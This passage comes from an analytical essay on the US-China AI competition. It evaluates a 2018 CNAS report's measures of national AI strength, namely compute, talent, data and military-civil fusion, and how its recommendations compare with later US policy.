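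The best models are much closer together. The usual yardstick is Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and pick the better one. In May 2023, as Fortune (2026) reports from Stanford University's annual AI Index, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 and a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes this as a lead of 2.7 percent. The percentage means little, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters:

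share of comparisons the stronger model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

People would prefer the American model about 85 percent of the time with a gap of 300 points, but about 56 percent of the time with a gap of 39. Arena probably understates the gap between models, since many questions people ask chatbots are easy enough for both. The two models could be nearly equal in chat even if one lags by seven months on long and difficult tasks, as McGuire estimates.

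Even so, five American companies own about fourteen times as much computing power as all of China's companies, and this has given the United States only a modest lead in the best models. Scharre had expected a larger one. In an early 2023 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he said that without the hardware China "simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability". Two years later, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model. Copying and distillation explain part of this, and Arena doesn't measure how many users a country has the chips to serve.

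Compute is a better guide to which countries are missing from the frontier. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else". In Epoch's estimates up to August 2026, charted in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the two countries account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. All other countries, including India and Russia, account for the small remainder. This bears out the 2018 report's concerns about Indian funding, but its forecast for India's economy cannot be checked until 2035.

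The chart is a poor test of what the study said about Russia because, as Poleg notes, it describes a database of notable models, not all national capability. A drone also doesn't need a frontier model to find a target. After a visit to Ukraine, Scharre told the Carnegie Council that companies there were developing autonomy in response to electronic jamming, which a country can do even if it is far behind in training compute.

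Taiwan's absence from both the three case studies and the shorter sketches is another gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, but a single Taiwanese company makes most of the chips inside the world's AI data centres. The CNAS report treated compute mainly as something a country has, and paid less attention to who makes it and who could cut off the supply.

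The United States still leads in AI talent, but its lead is less secure. In the 2023 interview Scharre said that more than half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to America for graduate school, and that 90 percent of those who took a doctorate there stayed. Stanford HAI finds that the United States still has by far the most AI researchers and developers. But The Next Web reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. A fall in arrivals takes years to shrink a large workforce, so the damage may not yet show in American AI models.

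China leads on measures of volume. It files 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, produces 23.2 percent of publications and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. The United States has more of the top models and of the most influential patents. Because the six elements are not weighted, one can call either country the leader by choosing a measure that favours it. Compute and talent have been the most informative of the six so far, compute because it separates two countries from all the others, and talent because the United States depends so heavily on people from abroad. Organisational adoption may matter more than either in the long run, but nobody can measure it as well as they can measure compute by counting chips.

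### Is China's data an advantage?

*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* warned that only the right data helps, but counted China's "vast swaths of data" among its strengths because state control of the internet lets it collect data more systematically than the United States can. Others went further. *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (Ryseff, 2020) reported that Chinese experts saw a large population and lax privacy controls as a durable advantage. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called China "the new Saudi Arabia" of data.

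*Messier than Oil*, a paper on military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rejects comparisons of countries' total data and looks at one application at a time. For each, the advantage goes to the country that first has its data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready to train an algorithm. Commercial data is unlikely to help China much in military operations, because a military system has to be trained on data from the environment it will work in. As *The Geopolitics of Data* points out in a summary of the CSET paper, the Chinese government can requisition data from companies in a way the American government can't, but much of what it would get is useless to an army. Goldman and Grossman (2026) similarly think military advantage depends on the whole process of collecting data, building models and getting them into military systems.

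Scharre has since disputed the claim about commercial data as well. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he argued that a company's users matter more than a country's population. Facebook and YouTube each had more than 2 billion users, while WeChat, China's main messaging service, had 1.2 billion. China also restricts what its companies can do with consumer data, partly because the Communist Party does not want anyone else to have its powers of surveillance. The United States has no federal privacy law, so companies there are freer to use consumer data than companies in China, contrary to the usual picture of the two countries.

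China clearly has the right data for one field, facial recognition. About half of the world's one billion surveillance cameras are in China, by Scharre's figures, and Chinese companies have been at the forefront of the technology. But pictures of Chinese faces are less useful for recognising other people, and they are no use for training a system to fly a fighter aircraft.

Language models have weakened the argument further. They learn largely from public text, which developers in both countries can gather, and careful selection can make up for size. In Stanford's 2026 index, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which Stanford attributes to pruning and curating its training data. Real data still matters, since synthetic data has not replaced it in the main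 stage of training. The 2018 warning about the right kind of data has therefore held up much better than the remark about how much data China has.

### Is China better at public-private cooperation?

"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" was more definite here. It said China had "a significant edge in public-private integration" and contrasted military-civil fusion with the cultural divide between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. That divide was real, as Google showed when it withdrew from Project Maven after employees refused to work on it. But the China study's evidence on military-civil fusion consisted of policies, speeches and corporate roles, with little on what companies had delivered to the army.

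Kania, one of the report's four authors, returned to the subject with Lorand Laskai in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). They listed as a myth the belief that fusion gave China a clear, perhaps decisive, advantage in defence, and called fusion "primarily aspirational". Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. State-owned arms companies protected their monopolies, and commercial work often paid better. Licensing rules also excluded companies with foreign investors, including many leading technology firms. It remained unclear what the "national team" companies owed the state.

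Money and coercion had not solved the problem. More than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion had announced a total of $68.5 billion, but some may have claimed more than they raised, and others may have passed the money back to the state-owned arms industry. No law required companies to take part. The state could force a company to hand over a particular technology, but companies found ways to resist. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it printed the data on paper. Chinese experts regarded the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion.

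Kania and Laskai did not think the policy was harmless, and Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that it was a "consequential component" of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States. Later evidence suggests that she was right to keep watching it. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The companies without reported state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners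 were state-owned companies or defence-affiliated institutes.

These findings are compatible with the 2 percent figure because the two measure different things. Three-quarters of 338 is about 250 companies, which could be most of the army's regular AI suppliers and still a tiny part of China's technology sector. The contracts were also small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. McFaul and colleagues had only public notices, so they missed classified purchases, and they relied on companies' own reports of who owned them. They could not tell whether the fusion policy had caused the change.

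Researchers still disagree about how well China's military-civil fusion policy works. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, credits it with speeding up the country's military modernisation. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* finds the army's requests for proposals strikingly specific, probably because the army is trying to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional arms industry. War on the Rocks, however, describes persistent corruption in major military projects and new efforts to bring procurement under control. Beijing now uses the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often, but *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion* argues that it kept the strategy and dropped the phrase because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington.

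None of this compares China with the United States, as a claim about an "edge" requires. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the Pentagon's share of the world's research and development spending had dropped from 36 percent in 1960 to 3 percent, and that its buying procedures were never designed to bring in commercial technology. Both militaries have set up offices to deal with technology companies, the American in Silicon Valley and the Chinese in Shenzhen, and he considered the competition between them level. On the evidence available, "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" presented China's ambition as an advantage it already had. China has since come somewhat closer to achieving that ambition.

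### From six elements to four

Scharre (2023) revised the list in *Four Battlegrounds* to data, computing power, talent and institutions. He explained in interviews that machine learning needs data, computing hardware and algorithms, but algorithms are very hard to keep from others, so a lasting advantage has to come from data or hardware. He said talented people and capable institutions then turn these into something useful.

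Institutions cover both the organisations and the public-private cooperation of the 2018 list. Combining them makes sense, because a military that can't buy from a start-up has a problem with both. Willingness to act is no longer a separate element. CNAS's description of the book calls institutions "maybe the most critical" of the four. In her review, *Reimagining Democracy’s Defense*, Siddarth (2023) agrees that they matter most but thinks four battlegrounds are too few. She finds too little in the book about the concentration of AI in a handful of companies, workers who lose out, and how citizens might have a say in how governments use the technology.

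Scharre kept data on the list in his book, even though he had done much to undermine the idea of a Chinese data advantage. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic leaves it off a shorter list. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says the race to the frontier is about "power, talent, and chips", and by power he means electricity. Anthropic lobbies for easier permits for power supplies and for limits on chip exports, so the list suits its interests, but the addition of electricity is hard to dispute. The 2018 CNAS report mentioned electricity only as a running cost, which better chips would reduce. The Next Web's summary of the Stanford figures puts China ahead in energy infrastructure, so adding electricity would credit China with a strength that both of Scharre's lists left out.

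## The recommendations and their influence on US policy

"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" ends with eleven recommendations to the US government. It recommends that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy lead the work across federal agencies, as it had under Obama, and that Congress set priorities and fund them. Most of the recommendations have some later official counterpart, though that doesn't prove the report caused it.

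| Recommendation | What the authors asked for | Main later US action |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A national AI strategy | Executive Order 13859, February 2019; AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
| Research and development | A refreshed federal research plan, plus one for national security | New versions of the general plan, June 2019 and May 2023 |
| Funding | More money for security research that companies won't pay for, and common measures of spending | DARPA's $2 billion AI campaign, September 2018 |
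| Acquisitions | Faster adoption of AI tools across government | White House memoranda on federal AI use and purchasing, April 2025; Pentagon AI Acceleration Strategy, January 2026 |
| Safety | More safety research, and "red teams" that attack systems before the government uses them | Pentagon AI principles, February 2020; AI Safety Institute, November 2023, renamed in June 2025 |
| Metrics | A programme to track AI progress and its spread worldwide | No comprehensive programme; official tests of Chinese models from 2025 |
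| Education | Investment in science and technical education, and help for workers | Executive order on AI in schools, April 2025 |
| Immigration | Policies that attract and keep top AI talent | An October 2023 order to ease visas, revoked in January 2025; a $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visas, September 2025 |
| Data | Rules on collecting, storing and using data | No general law; limits on bulk transfers of personal data to China and some other countries, April 2025 |
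| Competition | Protection against theft, export limits, and reform of foreign-investment reviews | Foreign-investment and export-control laws, August 2018; chip controls from October 2022 |
| Norms | International principles for AI in national security | Political declaration on military AI, February 2023 |

None of the eleven recommendations specifies a funding amount, a deadline or a measure of success. The one on immigration is a single sentence calling for policies to attract and keep the best AI talent, and it names no visa. A few recommendations include something more concrete, such as red teams, a clearinghouse for research funding, or reform of the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. But later events that match such general advice are easy to find, so a table with matches for nearly every recommendation is weak evidence of the authors' foresight.

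One of the more concrete proposals was for the White House budget office to develop common measures of AI spending. The analytics firm Govini estimated that the Pentagon spent $2.4 billion on AI in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* cites later figures from the same research service, in which unclassified Pentagon spending on AI grew over five years from $600 million to a proposed $2.5 billion for fiscal 2021. Bloomberg counted about $4 billion of defence AI research in fiscal 2020, while Scharre's figure was $5 billion. These estimates can't all cover the same things. In September 2019, the White House published a total for non-defence AI research of nearly $1 billion for the coming year. Three months later, CNAS was still asking for an official definition of AI, partly so that the government could track its spending.

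The Pentagon has also struggled for years to adopt AI. It set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces and merged it into a larger office in 2022. A headline in ExecutiveGov's *DoD Seeks to Establish AI Development Principles; Brendan McCord Comments* gives that office's latest name as the Super Intelligence Office. In 2018, *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* called on the government to break down "barriers to innovation". Many of those barriers evidently remained in January 2026, when the Pentagon released its new strategy and Hegseth, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

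Policy on competition has changed the most. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) says the United States has "significantly altered" its approach to semiconductors and advanced computing. That approach has not moved steadily in one direction since then. In December 2025, the Trump administration opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which CNAS analysts have since set out to explain. The 2023 declaration was a real diplomatic step on norms, but Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Council on Foreign Relations, February 2026) that cooperation is falling behind.

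### Laws already on their way

The matches may instead have arisen because the report reflected a consensus that the same circle of people was already forming. There is good evidence for such a consensus. Scharre had co-written an article in November 2017 on how the United States could lead the world in AI. On 14 July 2018, eleven days before the competition report appeared, Defense One ran a story headlined "U.S. Needs a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, Lawmakers and Experts Say".

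Some of the report's apparent successes predate it. The Pentagon's order establishing the JAIC is dated 27 June 2018, four weeks before the report was published. In CNAS's *Transcript* (2018) of a briefing that March, Robert Work had already credited the idea to the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon chaired by Eric Schmidt. Schmidt later said that the board had "a little bit of a role" in suggesting and promoting the centre, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*.

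The defence authorisation law of August 2018 reformed foreign-investment reviews, as the report recommended, but Congress had nearly finished the law when the report was published on 25 July. The House Armed Services Committee published its summary of the final text the same day, and the House passed the law the next day. The law also reformed export controls, gave one senior Pentagon official responsibility for coordinating AI, and created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which NSCAI's *Final Report* describes as having a mandate to advise the president and Congress on AI and national security. The 2018 report cited the bill for the commission, which Representative Elise Stefanik had introduced on 20 March.

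Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019, is a better candidate for the report's influence because it came almost seven months later. It covered several subjects on the CNAS list, including research, access to data, education and the protection of America's technological advantage. However, it left out immigration and added technical standards and the removal of regulatory barriers. A White House presentation published by NIST (2019), the federal standards agency, traces the initiative to feedback from an AI summit held on 10 May 2018, before any part of the CNAS series had appeared. The order's drafters could still have drawn on the report, but they had plenty of other material.

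The report came too late to prompt Stefanik's bill, but its authors may still have influenced it. Scharre testified in January 2018 to the House subcommittee on emerging threats, which Stefanik chaired, ten weeks before she introduced the bill. CNAS launched its AI task force on 15 March, five days before the bill. At the launch Work called for a national AI agency and for leadership from the White House, perhaps through a special commission. His speech was too close to the bill's introduction to have produced it, but earlier conversations may have contributed.

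### The task force and the government

Work and Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the task force of former officials, academics and executives. Scharre was its executive director, Horowitz its research director, and Allen and Kania were on its research team. Scharre expected the members to "help to inform" the reports CNAS would publish later that year, but did not require them to agree on recommendations. The competition report therefore carries only its authors' names, and the whole task force did not necessarily endorse it.

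Many of these people also held government posts. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) lists Work as vice chairman of the fifteen-member commission and Moore as a commissioner, so both chairs of the task force helped write the most prominent official advice on the subject. Allen joined the JAIC in 2019. Horowitz later led a Pentagon policy office for emerging capabilities.

Two less prominent members were closer to the drafting of US policy. Lynne Parker, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, belonged to the task force when it started. *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe’s approach to regulation* (Reilly, 2021) reports that she moved to the White House science office in August 2018. Her biography for SC19, a supercomputing conference, credits her with helping to lead development of the 2019 executive order. Brendan McCord was on the research team.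 He ran machine learning at the Pentagon's innovation unit in Silicon Valley while he was a CNAS fellow, according to CNAS's *Brendan McCord*. Brookings describes him as a founder of the JAIC and an author of the Defense Department's AI strategy.

Such links prove access and make influence plausible, but they are poor evidence of its direction, because several of these people had worked on AI policy in government before they came to CNAS. As deputy secretary of defense, Work signed the memorandum that started Project Maven in April 2017. Parker had helped to lead the writing of the Obama administration's 2016 research plan, and Ed Felten, another member of the task force, had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House. When the competition report called for a new version of that plan, it was partly recommending work that task force members had already done in government. CNAS (2021) announced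 that José-Marie Griffiths, an NSCAI commissioner, and Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, had also joined the task force. The task force continued until 2023, according to CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)*.

Horowitz is the best example of influence through people. The competition report recommended that the United States lead in developing international norms for AI in national security. He was running his Pentagon office when the State Department launched the declaration on military AI in February 2023, and his office worked on it, so one of the four authors helped carry out his own recommendation. That is stronger evidence than a shared committee membership, but it shows the influence of an expert in office. Horowitz had been writing about autonomous weapons for CNAS since at least 2015 and would probably have worked on the declaration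 without the competition report.

Some members also had a commercial interest in the advice. The task force included executives from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and from SparkCognition, an AI company whose customers included the US Air Force. In the CNAS announcement of the task force, SparkCognition's founder, Amir Husain, called the arrangement a partnership, but that doesn't establish that the company paid for anything. The web edition of the competition report names no funder. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave CNAS money for AI work in 2017 and 2018, but the known grants paid for a separate project by Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary.

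### Citations and shared ideas

The Congressional Research Service's January 2019 report on AI and national security, written to brief Congress six months after the series appeared, cites none of the three reports in its 241 notes. If officials used the series, some of their documents might be expected to cite it. The research service's report does often cite earlier work by the same authors. More than a dozen notes refer to *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania's 2017 CNAS study of the Chinese military, and about ten to the report Allen had written with Taniel Chan. The research service had also interviewed Scharre in September 2017.

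Its analysts clearly knew and valued these authors, but they apparently found the detailed studies more useful than a series that summarised the field. This is fair evidence that the series had limited direct use in one important place. It is weaker evidence about the White House, because executive orders don't cite their sources in footnotes.

The report may also have influenced the Pentagon's AI principles. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the Pentagon adopted these five principles the following February. In its supporting document, *AI Principles*, the board compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, the same two examples the competition report uses, but does not cite CNAS. It also uses two of the primer's examples, the turtle mistaken for a rifle and the misread stop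 sign, and for these it refers readers to an article from MIT, whose researchers made the turtle.

These parallels do not establish that officials borrowed from the report, because the ideas were already widespread. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had been calling AI "the new electricity" since at least 2017. At the March 2018 briefing, Work placed AI after industrialisation, electrification and computing in a series of technological waves that had changed war, and the competition report made a similar argument in July. He also attributed to President Eisenhower the view that economic competitiveness has to come before military strength. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* likewise predicts that the country with the most productive economy will be best placed to lead the world. Officials could have taken that idea from Horowitz and his co-authors, from Work or from several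 decades of American strategic writing.

On the danger that AI might cause unintended escalation, the Defense Innovation Board does cite two other pieces of CNAS work: Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report on losing control of military technology, and a project on AI and international stability. But the board had many other sources. It based its work on a duty that the August 2018 defence law gave to the Pentagon, and the U.S. Department of Defense quotes Shanahan describing 15 months of outreach to industry, government, universities and the public. The citations are good evidence that the board read the CNAS work, but they can't show that it would have decided differently without it.

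### *The American AI Century*

In December 2019, seventeen months after the competition report, CNAS published *The American AI Century*, whose authors included Horowitz and Scharre. Its 25 recommendations, in seven areas, are much more specific than those in the 2018 report. The earlier report had called for more money, and *The American AI Century* called for $25 billion a year in federal AI research by fiscal 2025. That was about five times existing spending, which it put at about $4 billion for defence and nearly $1 billion for everything else.

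The immigration advice also became specific. CNAS wanted to raise the cap on H-1B visas and remove it for people with advanced degrees. It also proposed visas, not tied to an employer, for foreign students who agreed to work in the United States for ten years. It replaced a general call to restrict sensitive exports with a recommendation for export controls on the machines that make semiconductors, coordinated with Japan, the Netherlands and other producers. It also recommended incentives for domestic chip factories.

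In its new list, CNAS again recommended that the government permanently monitor AI progress worldwide, lead on norms and train more people in science and technology. It also criticized the American AI Initiative for setting no budget targets. In effect, CNAS judged that the government had not yet done much of what the 2018 report had recommended.

The outcomes of the report's specific recommendations differed greatly by subject. In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor manufacturing. That October the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. On immigration, Congress has not raised the visa cap, and the $100,000 visa fee introduced in 2025 went against the spirit of the advice. The government thus acted on CNAS's ideas where officials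 already saw a contest with China, but did much less where competing required admitting more foreigners. This suggests that politics did more than the quality of the advice to determine which recommendations succeeded.

CNAS is hard to separate from the government it was advising. *The American AI Century* discussed an interim report that the NSCAI had published six weeks earlier, which called for action on research, talent, military uses, the protection of American advantages and cooperation with allies. Work, the commission's vice chairman, wrote the foreword to the CNAS report, and in March 2020 the commission issued recommendations on many of the same subjects. In 2021, The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* described the commission's final report as strengthening a view of competition that senior officials in both parties already held.

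Like CNAS, the think tank CSET argued for chip controls, and it published its own proposals for restricting chipmaking equipment around the same time. Tarun Chhabra, who directed technology policy at the National Security Council when the Biden administration introduced the 2022 controls, had been a fellow at CSET.
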